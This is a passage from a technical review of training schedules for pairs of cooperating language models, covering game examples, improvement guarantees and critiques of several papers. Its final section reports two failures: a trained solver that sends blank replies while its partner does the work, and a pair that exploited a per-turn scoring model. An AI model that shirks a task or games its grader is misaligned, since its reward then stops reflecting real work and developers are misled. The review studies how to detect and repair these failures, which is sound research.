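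This endless swapping depends on both models taking large steps. *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kuba, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two agents that each draw a random number and share a reward equal to the product of the two. The first agent's number starts with an average of −0.25 and the second's with an average of 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.0625. Each update can move an average by up to 1. The first agent should raise its average because its partner's is positive, and the second should lower its average because its partner's is negative. If both make the full move together, the averages become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls to −0.5625. If the first agent moves alone, the expected reward rises to 0.1875. Its average is now positive, so the second agent raises its own to 1.25, and the expected reward reaches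 0.9375.

With steps of only 0.1, simultaneous updates would have changed the averages to −0.15 and 0.15 and improved the reward to −0.0225. Alternation therefore helps most when a model's partner might otherwise change a lot before the model responds.

### The climbing game

In a larger example, the climbing game, a pair can improve in every phase and still miss the best solution. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998) introduced the game, in which two agents each choose one of three actions and receive the same payoff. The version below is from *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020).

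| First agent's action | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B | Second agent plays C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| C | 11 | −30 | 0 |

The highest payoff is 11, when the first agent plays C and the second plays A. But if the agents begin by choosing at random, these actions look bad. The first agent's average payoff is −6.3 for C and 3.7 for A, while the second agent's is −6.3 for A and 1.7 for C. The first agent therefore starts with A and the second with C, for a payoff of 5. When the second agent learns, it switches to B, which is a better reply to A, and the payoff rises to 6. The first agent then also switches to B, and the payoff rises to 7. Neither agent can now gain by changing alone. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this kind of failure as relative overgeneralisation, in which an action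 looks bad because it does badly with most of the partner's actions, although it does very well with one.

Claus and Boutilier observed the same kind of path in their simulations. They also proved that, under certain conditions, their learners almost surely reach an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. One condition is that the agents keep trying all their actions but explore less and less often. Some of their learners recorded the value of every combination of the agents' actions, and others only the value of their own actions. The extra information helped surprisingly little, because both kinds of learner still chose the best reply to what the partner usually did.

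One remedy is to make the learners optimistic. Claus and Boutilier tried judging each action by its best payoff across all of the partner's possible actions. In the climbing game, this would lead the first agent to C and the second to A, because both actions can earn 11. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) applies a related idea to modern training algorithms and reaches the best payoff in this game, while the ordinary version of the algorithm stops at a local optimum.

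Optimism can go wrong when there are several equally good solutions. Claus and Boutilier tested optimistic agents in a game with two best combinations and a penalty for mixing them up. Purely optimistic agents did badly because they had no way to know which combination to aim for. When the agents also considered how likely the partner was to choose the matching action, they reached a best combination every time. With language models, a solver also sometimes succeeds by luck, and an optimistic planner could mistake one lucky answer for evidence of a promising plan.

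A developer could also run the training several times from different starting points. In the notation example, if q were equally likely to start anywhere between 0 and 1, one run would end at the worse solution 41% of the time, but three independent runs would all do so only 7% of the time. However, the runs usually begin with the same pretrained models, so they may well share an initial preference and end at the same solution. Reliably escaping such local optima is still a research problem. *QSIM* (2026), for example, tests a new algorithm on the climbing game.

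### What the improvement guarantees are worth

Kuba and colleagues propose heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimisation (HATRPO), which updates the agents one after another in a random order. Each update takes account of those before it. For example, if the first agent's update has raised the probability of one of its actions from 0.2 to 0.3, a sample containing that action counts 1.5 times as much when the second agent learns.

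Kuba and colleagues prove that the new joint score is at least

J(old) + the sum over agents of (L − C × KL), with C = 4γε/(1 − γ)².

L is the improvement that the old data predict for an agent's update, and KL is the largest divergence between its old and new policies on any input. With discount γ, a reward t steps in the future counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. ε is the size of the largest advantage. Each agent can make its part of the sum zero by keeping its policy unchanged, so if every agent chooses the update that maximises its part, the sum can't be negative and J never falls.

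They also prove that, if every order of updates has a fixed chance of occurring, all the policies the algorithm keeps returning close to are equilibria. This result therefore allows the outcome with payoff 7 in the climbing game. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later placed HATRPO in a wider family of algorithms with similar guarantees.

*SAT* (Sequential Agent Tuning; Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to language models. It updates a team's models in turn, as alternating training does, but each turn is short and all the models in a round learn from the same batch of interactions. With high probability, the improvement in one round is at least the gain minus the other three terms in the table below, summed over the models.

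| Term | Amount for each model | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | κ√δ − aδ | The improvement the update should bring, where κ measures how steeply the score rises and a how quickly the rise flattens |
| Shift penalty | 2γA/(1 − γ)² × √(δ/2) | The cost of reaching situations that were rarer under the old policy |
| Bias penalty | ζ/(1 − γ) | The error in estimating advantages, including from reusing old samples |
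| Sampling error | A/(1 − γ) × √(log(2n/c)/(2N)) | The error from having only N interactions |

Here δ is the KL radius, the furthest a model may move in one update. A is the largest advantage, n is the number of models and c is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The bias ζ arises partly because SAT caps the weight of old samples at 1. If a partner's update has doubled the probability of an action, samples with that action should have a weight of 2.

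The shift penalty makes the guarantee extremely loose. With a discount of 0.99, a KL radius of 0.01 and a maximum advantage of 1, the penalty is 19,800 × 0.0707, or about 1,400 for each model. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the total discounted return cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the score can never fall by more than 100. The theorem guarantees only that it won't fall by more than roughly 1,400.

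Smaller updates do not solve this. Xie and colleagues also derive an upper bound on how much an update of a given size can improve the score, A√(2δ)/(1 − γ). In this example the bound is 14.1, and the penalty is 99 times as large. Both amounts are proportional to √δ, so the penalty is γ/(1 − γ) times the bound however small the update. For any discount above 0.5, the penalty exceeds the largest possible gain, so the formula can never guarantee an improvement.

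HATRPO's penalty has a better form because it is proportional to the KL divergence. At a divergence of 0.01, the penalty is 396, which is still far too large. At 0.000003, it is only 0.12, while the first agent's update could still bring a gain of up to 0.24. The guaranteed improvement can then be positive, but it is at most 0.12 on a scale of 100, which is tiny, and no other step size would do much better.

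These figures apply to long interactions. When a planner writes one plan and a solver gives one answer, we can treat each complete response as a single action. The learner then faces no later situations, so the discount is effectively zero and the shift penalty disappears. The improvement is still difficult to measure from samples. With a discount of 0.99, two models and a 5% chance of failure, SAT's formula gives about 22,000 interactions per model as the number needed to reduce the sampling error to 1 point out of 100.

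A method with a loose guarantee can still work, but the theorem can't explain its success. Kuba and colleagues tested HATRPO on simulated robots in which each agent controlled one part of the body. It earned more reward than two methods whose agents shared their weights and one whose agents did not. In almost all the tasks, it also beat a version of itself that needs less computation and clips its updates instead of enforcing a KL limit, which gives some support for enforcing limits on step size. The comparison with the shared-weight methods is harder to interpret, because they differed from HATRPO in both weight sharing and update schedule.

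### SAT in practice

Xie and colleagues trained teams of three small language models on mathematics, logic puzzles, planning and tasks that require asking for missing information. Their main claim is that a team of three 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models outperforms a single 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-32B, on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition. But the paper's main table lists the team's scores as 86.3% and 76.7%, while the accompanying text gives 70.3% and 63.4%. Qwen3-32B scored 81.4% and 72.9%, so the claim holds only if the table's scores are correct.

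The lower AIME scores seem more likely to be correct, because they and the 35.9% in the same row of the table average 56.5, which is the starting average in the experiments on replacing team members. That average covers the two competitions and one information-seeking task. The higher scores and their matching 45.3% average 69.4. If the lower scores are right, the team does about as well as three 8-billion-parameter models that debate and have a judge, which scored 71.1% and 61.7%. That would still be a good result for a team half the size, but it would not support the main claim.

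Neither set of scores shows that updating the models in turn was responsible. Xie and colleagues compare SAT with single models and with other kinds of teams, but not with the same team trained simultaneously.

They also replaced members of the trained team and continued training. The changes below are in points on the three-test average.

| Replacement in the team of three 4B models | Change |
|---|---:|
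| One member with Qwen3-0.6B | −4.6 |
| One member with LLaMA 3.1-8B | −0.6 |
| One member with Gemma-3-12B | +3.2 |
| Two members with Qwen3-8B | +10.4 |
| All three members with Qwen3-8B | +13.9 |

A team with one 4-billion and two 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, trained together from scratch, improved on the original team by 10.0 points. Replacing two members later gave nearly the same improvement, 10.4 points, so a developer who gets access to better models may not have to start again. But a larger replacement isn't always an improvement, as the LLaMA model shows.

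The theory behind these replacements requires the new model to start within a small KL radius of the old one. SAT does this by blending the two models' probabilities. If the old model chooses an action 10% of the time and the new one would choose it 90% of the time, a radius of 0.01 allows the blended model to choose it at most about 14.5% of the time. The guarantee therefore covers only a replacement that at first behaves almost exactly like its predecessor, and most of its advantage has to come from further training.

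Xie and colleagues also report how often the first round of training violated the rule that scores should not fall. The rate was 2.7% for the original team and between 2.5% and 4.7% after replacements. Declines were rare, but the trained teams did not improve at every step.

### When one model's gain is the other's loss

When two models have opposed rewards, alternating training can cycle because there is no shared score for both to improve. In the game of matching pennies, each model chooses heads or tails. The first earns 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ, and the second earns the opposite, so their rewards always sum to zero. Suppose both start on heads and the second model learns first. It switches to tails, the first model follows, the second switches back to heads, and the first follows again. Each phase raises the learner's reward from -1 to 1, the maximum, but after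 four phases both models are back where they began.

The only equilibrium is for both models to choose heads or tails with equal probability. Alternating best responses need not stay there even if they reach it, because every policy earns the same average reward against a partner that chooses evenly. The learner could switch to always playing heads without lowering its average reward, and the partner would exploit this in the next phase.

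Real tasks are rarely as purely cyclic as matching pennies, where nothing learned in one phase is useful in the next. In *PasoDoble*, one model (the Proposer) writes questions that the other (the Solver) tries to answer. The Proposer might turn to geometry once the Solver has become good at algebra, then return to algebra if the Solver forgets it. But a Solver that keeps its old skills would come out of each cycle stronger.

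Alternating training behaves differently when the steps are short. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras, 2019) studies games in which each player repeatedly adjusts its strategy a little in the direction that currently helps it. In the simplest case, the first player controls a number x and earns xy, while the second controls y and earns −xy. Kuba and colleagues' example uses the same product, but here only the first player wants it to be large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0.

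Suppose both numbers start at 1 and each player moves by half the current slope of its reward. If they update simultaneously, x becomes 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5 and y becomes 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The squared distance from the equilibrium, x² + y², grows from 2 to 2.5, then by another 25% at every later step. The pair therefore spirals outward, and after 20 steps it is more than nine times as far from the equilibrium as at the start.

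If they alternate, x still moves to 1.5, but the second player now responds to the new value, so y becomes 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.25. The next round takes the pair to 1.625 and −0.5625. The quantity x² + y² + 0.5xy is 2.5 at the start and after each round, so the pair stays on a fixed ellipse and never reaches the centre. Bailey and colleagues prove that a similar quantity stays constant in all games of this form, and that the strategies stay bounded and keep returning close to earlier positions as long as the steps aren't too large.

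The average position does approach the equilibrium. Each update adds 0.5y to x, so the sum of the past values of y is the total change in x divided by 0.5. Since x stays within a limited range, so does that sum, and dividing it by a growing number of rounds brings the average of y toward zero. This is of limited use for language models, because averaging two models' weights doesn't average their behaviour.

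These results also depend on each player taking only one small step per turn. If each phase continues until the learner has found its best response, opposed models can cycle, as players do in matching pennies. If each model's reward rises during its own phase and falls during its partner's, the models may be cycling, and the developer should compare the latest pair with saved earlier versions before training for longer.

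### Leading and following

So far, the learner has treated its partner's policy as fixed. In a leader–follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, the leader instead anticipates how the follower will respond and chooses its policy accordingly. The leader commits to that policy, and the follower then chooses its best response.

This solves the notation problem. An ordinary learner whose partner uses A 70% of the time compares an expected score of 0.49 for A with 0.30 for B, and chooses A. A leader accounts for the partner adapting to either choice, so it compares 0.7 with 1.0 and chooses B. With a shared reward, a perfect leader always finds the best pair of policies, because it judges each of its options by the highest score the follower could help it achieve. However, to predict the follower's response to a new policy, a developer may have to train the follower against it, and repeat this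 for every policy the leader considers.

Wan and colleagues use this theory to argue that the solver should lead and the planner should follow. The solver establishes which kinds of steps it can carry out, and the planner then looks for plans made of those steps. If the planner led instead, the solver might learn only the few operations the plans require. Their argument borrows a result from prover–verifier games, in which one model tries to convince another that an answer is correct. When the verifier leads, it accepts all correct proofs and rejects all incorrect ones at equilibrium.

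The comparison with a planner and solver is imperfect. Wan and colleagues treat a solver's failure on a bad plan as the equivalent of rejecting a false proof, so they count it as a defect if the solver ignores a wrong plan and still finds the right answer. Someone who just wants the problem solved would welcome such a solver, though its success would not show whether the plans were good.

*ReMA*'s training procedure doesn't create a leader in this sense either. It updates the solver first, but the solver responds to the plans it currently receives without considering how the planner will later adapt, so in that phase it behaves like a follower. The paper's main equations also make the solver the follower, since they define its best policy as a response to the planner's. The leader–follower analysis is better read as a reason to want a capable solver early in training than as a proof of what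 *ReMA* converges to.

A developer can get closer to real leadership by giving the follower much longer phases than the leader, so that the follower adapts almost fully to each small change in the leader. Even then, a pair that has already settled on notation A stays there. If the leader uses B slightly more often, a fully adapted follower still responds as if the leader will use A, and the leader's score falls. The leader would have to switch largely to B and keep using it, at a score near zero, until the follower adapted.

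## Alternating, simultaneous or one-sided training: how to choose

Within each phase of alternating training, the learner's partner is fixed, as it is in one-sided training. Park and colleagues argue that a model may have little reason to collaborate with a partner that isn't learning. That would favour training the two models at once over either of these schedules. Direct comparisons are rare, and most of the experiments below changed something else along with the schedule.

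### A game about collaboration

Park and colleagues make their case with a simple game in which two models work on a hard question over several turns. In each turn, a model can act independently, using a conventional method, or collaborate by offering an exploratory idea. The exploratory idea is less likely to be right immediately, so it receives a lower reward. But after enough collaboration the models can solve the question, and from then on both receive the highest reward.

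In the two-turn version, both models must collaborate in the first turn to earn the highest reward in the second. (The paper's general definition counts each model's contributions separately, but its proof requires both models to collaborate in the same turn.) Let S be the reward for joint success, I the reward for acting independently and C the reward for contributing an idea. A model gains nothing by collaborating in the last turn, so only its choice in the first matters. A model that acts independently earns 2I in total. One that collaborates earns C + S if its partner also collaborates and C + I otherwise.

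If a frozen partner collaborates with probability π, the learner should collaborate when

π ≥ (I − C) / (S − I).

Suppose S is 1, I is 0.6 and C is 0.3. The threshold is then 0.3/0.4, or 75%. If the partner collaborates 70% of the time, the learner earns 1.18 on average by collaborating and 1.2 by acting independently, so its best response is to stop collaborating. When the models change places, the other one faces a partner that never collaborates, so it stops too. As in the example of notations A and B, alternation therefore ends in the worse of two equilibria, with each model earning 1.2 rather than the 1.3 it would earn if both collaborated.

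Park and colleagues then consider two learners. They give each model an entropy bonus, a reward for keeping its choices varied, and examine the equilibrium as the bonus shrinks towards zero. According to their proof, the models end up collaborating if

S > 3I − 2C.

The paper's statement of this result swaps I and C, which makes the condition look easier to meet than it is. The condition holds exactly when the threshold for π is below 50%. With the rewards above, S would have to exceed 1.2, so two learners would also end up acting independently.

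Raising the reward for contributing, C, from 0.3 to 0.45 separates the two cases, because the threshold falls to 0.15/0.4, or 37.5%. Two learners should then collaborate, but a model whose frozen partner collaborates only 30% of the time should still act independently.

### Exploration matters more than the schedule here

This result describes an equilibrium but not how to reach it, so it doesn't show that simultaneous training succeeds where alternation fails. Suppose both models start by collaborating 30% of the time and receive no entropy bonus. Each gets a higher reward by acting independently, so both move away from collaboration even if they learn at the same time.

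With an entropy bonus, alternation can succeed. If the bonus has weight τ, the learner's best response is to collaborate with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d/τ)), where d = 0.4π − 0.15.

Here d is how much more the learner earns by collaborating. If the partner collaborates 30% of the time and the weight is 0.1, d is −0.03 and the first model's best response is to collaborate 43% of the time. One-sided training would stop there. In alternating training, the partner then moves to 55%, the first model moves to 67%, and the pair eventually settles at about 88%. If both models started at 30% and responded simultaneously, they would pass through the same percentages.

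With an entropy bonus weight of only 0.02, the first response is to collaborate 18% of the time and the next 2%, so collaboration disappears. Both models must be able to learn, and they must keep trying collaboration before it increases their reward. A KL penalty is a poor substitute for the entropy bonus because it holds each model near its initial behavior, and that behavior is the problem here.

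A developer can also make joint success more valuable. In the original example, raising S above 1.2 would meet the condition for two learners. Park and colleagues do something similar with language models by adding bonuses, such as one for switching to a correct answer that most of the other models have already given. They describe the improvement as relatively modest.

### What the language-model experiments compare

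Park and colleagues also analyse games of 10 and 20 turns with 5,000 randomly drawn sets of rewards. They compare a learner whose frozen partner collaborates 50%, 60% or 70% of the time with two models that adapt to each other. The adapting models collaborate much more in the first turn. However, Park and colleagues did not train these models. They calculated the models' equilibrium by working backwards from the last turn, with an entropy bonus weighted at 0.1.

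The frozen partner in these games also collaborates with the same probability whatever the learner does. A language model with frozen weights still responds to what the learner writes, so a useful suggestion could make it more collaborative. One-sided training may therefore work better with language models than in these games.

Park and colleagues trained two Phi-3-mini models, each with 3.4 billion parameters, to discuss questions over three turns. They then tested groups of three. After training on questions about whether one statement follows from another, the groups' accuracy on school mathematics rose from 67.7% in the first turn to 72.0% in the third. The accuracy of untrained groups fell from 67.7% to 64.0%.

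The models seem to have become better at discussion rather than at the tasks themselves. In a separate test without discussion, trained models solved 60.4% or 61.1% of the mathematics problems, depending on which turn they had been trained for, compared with 60.9% for the original model. When Park and colleagues instead fine-tuned models to imitate 1,280 good discussions, third-turn accuracy fell by 11.4 points, to 52.5%.

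Park and colleagues conclude that training models individually isn't enough to produce effective collaboration. Their language-model experiments support reinforcement learning over prompting and imitation, but none of them trained one model beside a frozen partner, so the evidence against frozen partners comes only from the game.

### Learning the partner's quirks

A learner might also adapt too closely to a frozen partner. For example, a model that sells cars might learn that its simulated customer always accepts the third discount, and then do badly with customers who don't. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) report in *IB-RL* that training against a fixed counterpart encourages a model to exploit that counterpart's regularities instead of learning strategies that work with others.

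An alternative, isolated bilateral reinforcement learning, trains both sides on the same conversations. Each side has its own reward, advantages, mask and updates, so one side's reward never directly trains the other. On a vehicle telesales task, this method succeeded 89.6% of the time, versus 84.6% for the best method that trained only one side.

This five-point gain fits the explanation but doesn't establish it. Training the counterpart could also help by making the conversations harder as the learner improves. A better test would measure how much each model's success falls when it is paired with a counterpart it has never trained with. If exploiting regularities is the main problem, success should fall more for the model trained against a fixed counterpart.

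*Allspark* tests a model with new partners, although in a cooperative task. Its small "teacher" model learns while taking turns at reasoning with a frozen copy of the original model. A stronger model then replaces the copy, without further training of either model. The table shows how accurately Qwen3-4B answered with different 1.7-billion-parameter partners.

| Partner for Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | Reasoning |
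|---|---:|---:|
| None | 96.9% | 81.2% |
| Untrained model | 93.0% | 79.7% |
| Model trained to solve problems alone | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| Model trained beside its frozen copy | 96.1% | 82.8% |

The model trained beside its copy was the best partner, but the stronger model did barely better with it than with no partner. It answered one fewer mathematics question correctly and two more reasoning questions, out of 128 of each kind. The results are more useful for choosing how to train a partner. Training the small model alone raised its own mathematics accuracy from 81.3% to 89.8% but made it a worse partner than it had been before training. These figures come from one run of each method, and the same questions were also used to help select the version of the teacher.

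A larger experiment, with Inkling-Small as the teacher, produced clearer gains. The test was three attempts at each of 96 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. With the teacher, the larger Inkling model's best accuracy rose from 78.1% to 81.6%, or 10 more successes in 288 attempts. The same teacher also improved models from other developers. Kimi K2.6 gained 11.5 points, and Nemotron 3 Ultra gained 17.7 or 5.2 points, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do.

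Some of these gains may come from the procedure rather than the teacher's training. The baseline is the strong model working alone, so adding any second writer might have helped. The joint procedure also cuts off the reasoning at a limit and prompts for an answer, while a model working alone has to reach an answer without that prompt.

Even so, *Allspark* is evidence against a general rule that models trained with a frozen partner work only with that partner. The rewards may explain why its result differs from the telesales one. A seller can profit from a customer's predictable weakness, whereas the *Allspark* teacher earns a reward only if its partner reaches the right answer, so its partner's weaknesses mostly make the reward harder to earn. But *Allspark* doesn't compare its teacher with one whose partner also learned, so it shows that one-sided training can transfer to other partners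 but doesn't show whether it transfers better than training both models.

### When each model supplies the other's reward

*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing one-sided and simultaneous training directly. It trains two separate language models on mathematics problems without an answer key. Each model answers each problem 12 times, and each response earns 1 if it matches the other model's most common answer and 0 otherwise. The method then updates both models from the same batch of problems.

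In the comparison, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 50.4% on seven benchmarks before training. Its average rose to 54.9% when it was rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer, to 55.8% when the smaller Qwen2.5-3B acted as teacher and supplied the rewards, and to 57.4% when the two models taught each other. Yang and colleagues appear to have kept the teacher fixed when only the 3B model taught, though they don't say so explicitly.

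The smaller model improved from 42.1% to 47.8% in the simultaneous run, so its votes probably became a better guide, which may explain the extra 1.6 points. But confirming a difference this small would take repeated runs, and the simultaneous run also required training a second model.

Their theory helps to explain when a learning partner is better than a frozen one. Consider a single problem, and treat all wrong answers as the same answer. Let a and b be the probabilities that models A and B answer correctly. If V(b) is the probability that B's majority vote is correct, then

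rate of change of a = q(a) × (2V(b) − 1),

where q(a) is positive. A therefore improves if B's vote is usually right and gets worse if it is usually wrong, however accurate A is. For example, if B is right 40% of the time and votes with three answers, V(b) is 0.352. The second factor is −0.296, so A's accuracy falls.

Yang and colleagues prove that when two equally fast learners update simultaneously, both become correct if a + b is greater than 1 and both become wrong if it is less than 1. The same equation gives the outcome for the other schedules, if each phase of alternation lasts long enough for the learner to adapt almost fully.

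| Starting accuracy | Only A learns | Alternating, A first | Alternating, B first | Simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 90%, B 40% | A becomes wrong | Both wrong | Both right | Both right |
| A 20%, B 60% | A becomes right | Both right | Both wrong | Both wrong |

In the first row, simultaneous training works because A corrects B before B can mislead A for long. In the second row, it fails because A misleads B, so freezing B is safer. A reliable teacher should stay frozen while a weak student learns. With long alternating phases, the result depends entirely on which model teaches first.

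Yang and colleagues emphasise that their method enlarges the set of starting points from which both models become correct. If every pair of starting accuracies were equally likely, this set would cover half the possibilities, compared with a quarter when models learn from their own votes. But the set from which both become wrong would also grow from a quarter to a half, leaving average accuracy unchanged. The method helps when the models make different mistakes and the stronger model on each problem is strong enough to outweigh the weaker one. For example, if A starts at 90% accuracy and B at 20% on half the problems, and the reverse holds on the rest, both should eventually solve them all.

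The experiments support this emphasis on different mistakes. When Yang and colleagues paired Qwen and Llama models of similar size, exactly one model was right on 29–31% of problems before training, compared with 19–25% when they paired a model with itself. Across 12 training runs, pairs that still disagreed more at the end had also gained more over models that learned from their own votes.

Simultaneous training was also stable in these runs. Models that learned from their own votes sometimes collapsed late in training, and one cross-family pair finished about 22 points above them on a mathematics test. This is evidence against Li and colleagues' view that simultaneous updates are inherently unstable. However, the models in *Co-RL* never read each other's responses. Each model's rewards change as its partner learns, but its prompts don't, so the task shifts less than it would for a planner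 and a solver.

### Updating both roles from the same interactions

Wan and colleagues compared two ways of training a planner and a solver that converse over several turns. In one version, both roles shared one set of weights and learned at every step. In the other, the roles had separate weights and took turns learning for 10 steps at a time. The training set had only 133 mathematics problems, 19 from each of seven types.

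Both versions reached nearly 100% accuracy on these problems, but the version with shared weights got there noticeably faster. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training schedule, because the versions also differed in whether the roles shared weights. When they do, learning to solve a problem may also improve the model's plans.

Over 300 steps, the shared weights also received 300 updates, while each separate model received only 150. Alternation would therefore have looked slower even if every update had been equally useful. Accuracy on the training problems ended up almost the same, so the comparison is little help in predicting which pair would do better on new problems.

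A run with separate weights and simultaneous updates would help distinguish these explanations. Comparing it with the alternating run would show the effect of the schedule, and comparing it with the shared run would show the effect of sharing weights. Each model should receive the same number of updates in every run, and the developer should record how much text the models generated.

Simultaneous training can use generated text more efficiently than alternating training. Suppose a planner writes four plans and a solver attempts each one four times. The 16 attempts provide a score for every plan and a group of comparable answers for the solver, so both models can learn from them. In alternating training, only one model learns from those attempts. Its partner needs a new batch later, but that batch reflects how the updated model now behaves.

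### Exchanging jobs and setting questions

Role exchange, as in CORY (Ma et al., 2024), gives each model practice at answering both first and second. But each model still trains with only one partner, so role exchange doesn't prevent the two from adapting too closely to each other. It also works against specialisation, so it suits two general problem-solvers better than a planner and a solver.

Combining role exchange with alternating updates can leave one role untrained. Suppose model A answers first and learns during the first phase. If the models exchange roles exactly when the learner changes, model B will answer first while it learns in the next phase, and neither model will ever be trained to answer second. A developer can avoid this by exchanging roles within each phase.

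When one model writes questions for the other, the right difficulty changes as the solver improves. *R-Zero* (2025) trains the two models in turn. Its Challenger first learns to write questions that split a frozen Solver's answers about evenly, then stays frozen while the Solver learns from those questions. Freezing the Solver gives the Challenger a steady target, but a long Solver phase can leave the questions too easy. The Solver also learns from its own majority answers, which are least reliable on the evenly split questions the Challenger aims for.

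*Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) instead uses one model to set questions, solve them and judge the answers, and trains all three roles together. The question-setter's target moves with every update, but its questions have less time to become outdated. The two systems also differ in how they share weights and check answers, so we can't tell from their overall results which schedule is better.

### Which schedule to try first

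For separate models with different jobs and a shared reward, alternation is a reasonable default. It saves memory and lets a developer test each model's changes separately and undo a bad phase, but experiments so far don't show that it produces better pairs than simultaneous training. The table gives starting points for other conditions.

| Conditions | Schedule to try first | Strength of the evidence |
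|---|---|---|
| The models have different jobs and a shared reward, and memory is limited | Alternating | Mixed. Li and colleagues' pair gained about 10 points, but Wu and colleagues' pair lost more than 50 |
| The partner is too expensive to train, or the learner must later work with other models | One-sided | Moderate evidence that it can work. The *Allspark* teacher helped several new partners, but there was no comparison with a pair that learned together |
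| The two sides have different rewards, as in a sales conversation | Simultaneous, with separate updates | Limited. Wang and colleagues report a five-point gain on one task |
| The models supply each other's rewards and make different mistakes | Simultaneous | Moderate. Yang and colleagues found gains with several pairs, but only 1.6 points over a one-way teacher |
| One model is a reliable teacher and the other is weak | One-sided, with the teacher frozen | Theoretical, from the equation of Yang and colleagues |
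| Both roles share one set of weights | Simultaneous | Limited. Wan and colleagues found faster learning, but changed the weights and the schedule together |
| One model sets questions for the other | Alternating, with short phases | Weak. Published systems use both schedules |
| The models rarely collaborate at the start | Alternating or simultaneous, with more exploration or a larger joint reward | Theoretical, from the game of Park and colleagues |

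## How cooperation between the models fails, and how to detect it

Under any of these schedules, a pair's score can rise while the cooperation behind it gets worse. One model may end up doing all the work, the two may stop doing the jobs the developer gave them, or they may develop wording that nobody else can understand. These failures can occur even when both models pursue exactly the result the overseer wants, so a test of their final answers can easily miss them.

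### When one model stops contributing

A lazy agent is a model in a trained pair that contributes almost nothing while its partner does the work. A shared reward allows this because it depends only on the joint result. If a solver answers 75% of problems correctly without help, a planner that writes nothing useful still receives an average reward of 0.75.

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found lazy agents in the multi-turn version of *ReMA*, where the solver was the agent that stopped working. In one example, the task was to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The planner overlooked the second E and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The solver sent back a blank reply, the planner declared the problem finished, and the solver gave 2,520 as the answer. The correct answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260, which the solver could have found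 by counting the letters.

Zhang and colleagues measure how much one message affects the next by blocking the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text, to every token of the first message. They then use the KL divergence to compare the model's next-token probabilities with and without the block. Suppose the next word is "divide" with probability 0.9 when the message is visible and 0.5 when it is hidden. If there is only one alternative word, the divergence is about 0.37. If the probability is 0.9 either way, the divergence is zero and the message had no influence on that word.

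Before training, both roles had substantial influence. During *ReMA* training, the solver's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. Telling the solver never to give empty or trivial replies narrowed but did not close the gap.

The accuracy figures are weaker evidence. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the untrained pair scored 75.0% and the *ReMA* pair 74.4%, a difference of three problems. Wan and colleagues had already reported the same two scores, but their 75.0% came from one untrained model working alone, and their 74.4% from a pair with separate weights that exchanged one plan and one answer. Three of that pair's scores on other tests also match the *ReMA* scores that Zhang and colleagues reported, to two decimal places, so Zhang and colleagues may have reused earlier results. If they did, the small fall in accuracy would not come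 from the pair whose influence they measured.

Because the two roles share weights in the multi-turn version, the "lazy solver" is a single model that contributes a lot under one set of instructions and very little under another. The same problem could arise with two separate models, since both would still receive the shared reward, but these experiments don't show how often that happens.

### Dividing by the number of turns

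Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness partly to the way multi-turn GRPO divides each turn's contribution to the update by the number of turns in the conversation. Suppose the solver can open with a blank reply, which leads to a conversation of 2 turns, or with real work, which leads to 6. Both conversations end in the right answer, with an advantage of 1. The blank reply then has a weight of 1/2 and the real work a weight of 1/6, so training reinforces the blank reply three times as strongly. They prove that, in general, the shorter conversation gets the larger update unless the longer one's contribution before this division is larger by at least the ratio of the conversations' lengths, which is a factor of 3 in this example.

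Their formula penalises the shorter conversation more when the answer is wrong, although they say that it penalises it less and that the bias therefore still holds. With an advantage of −1, the blank reply gets −1/2 and the real work −1/6, so training discourages the blank reply more. If both kinds of reply succeed half the time, the gains and losses cancel on average for each. The division therefore favours short conversations among successes and long ones among failures, and it can't explain laziness by itself. It could still increase the effect of early luck, since a blank reply that happens to do well early on gets a large boost. Zhang and colleagues did find that conversations with lazy behaviour were shorter during the first 20 training steps.

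The repaired version removes the division, adds a reward for influence, and lets the solver discard its earlier work and start again. The influence reward compares how probable the next message is with and without the current one, then averages the result over messages that express nearly the same idea. The printed formula subtracts the two quantities in the wrong order and would reward messages that change nothing, so anyone implementing it should check the sign.

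The repaired pair reached 78.4% on MATH500, and both roles' influence grew during training. The table shows the results on OlympiadBench, a harder problem set, when Zhang and colleagues left out one change at a time.

| Version of the 7-billion-parameter pair | OlympiadBench |
|---|---:|
| *ReMA* | 42.58% |
| Repaired, but still dividing by the number of turns | 47.85% |
| Repaired, but without the influence reward | 45.31% |
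| Repaired, but without restarts | 50.58% |
| Fully repaired | 52.34% |

The influence reward mattered most here, though some of the overall improvement may have come from extra supervised examples, which GPT-4o helped write to teach the solver to restart. Zhang and colleagues also tried a more obvious remedy, having another model score every turn, but training collapsed after about 30 steps, which they attribute to the pair exploiting the scoring model.

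### Removing a message, or replacing it

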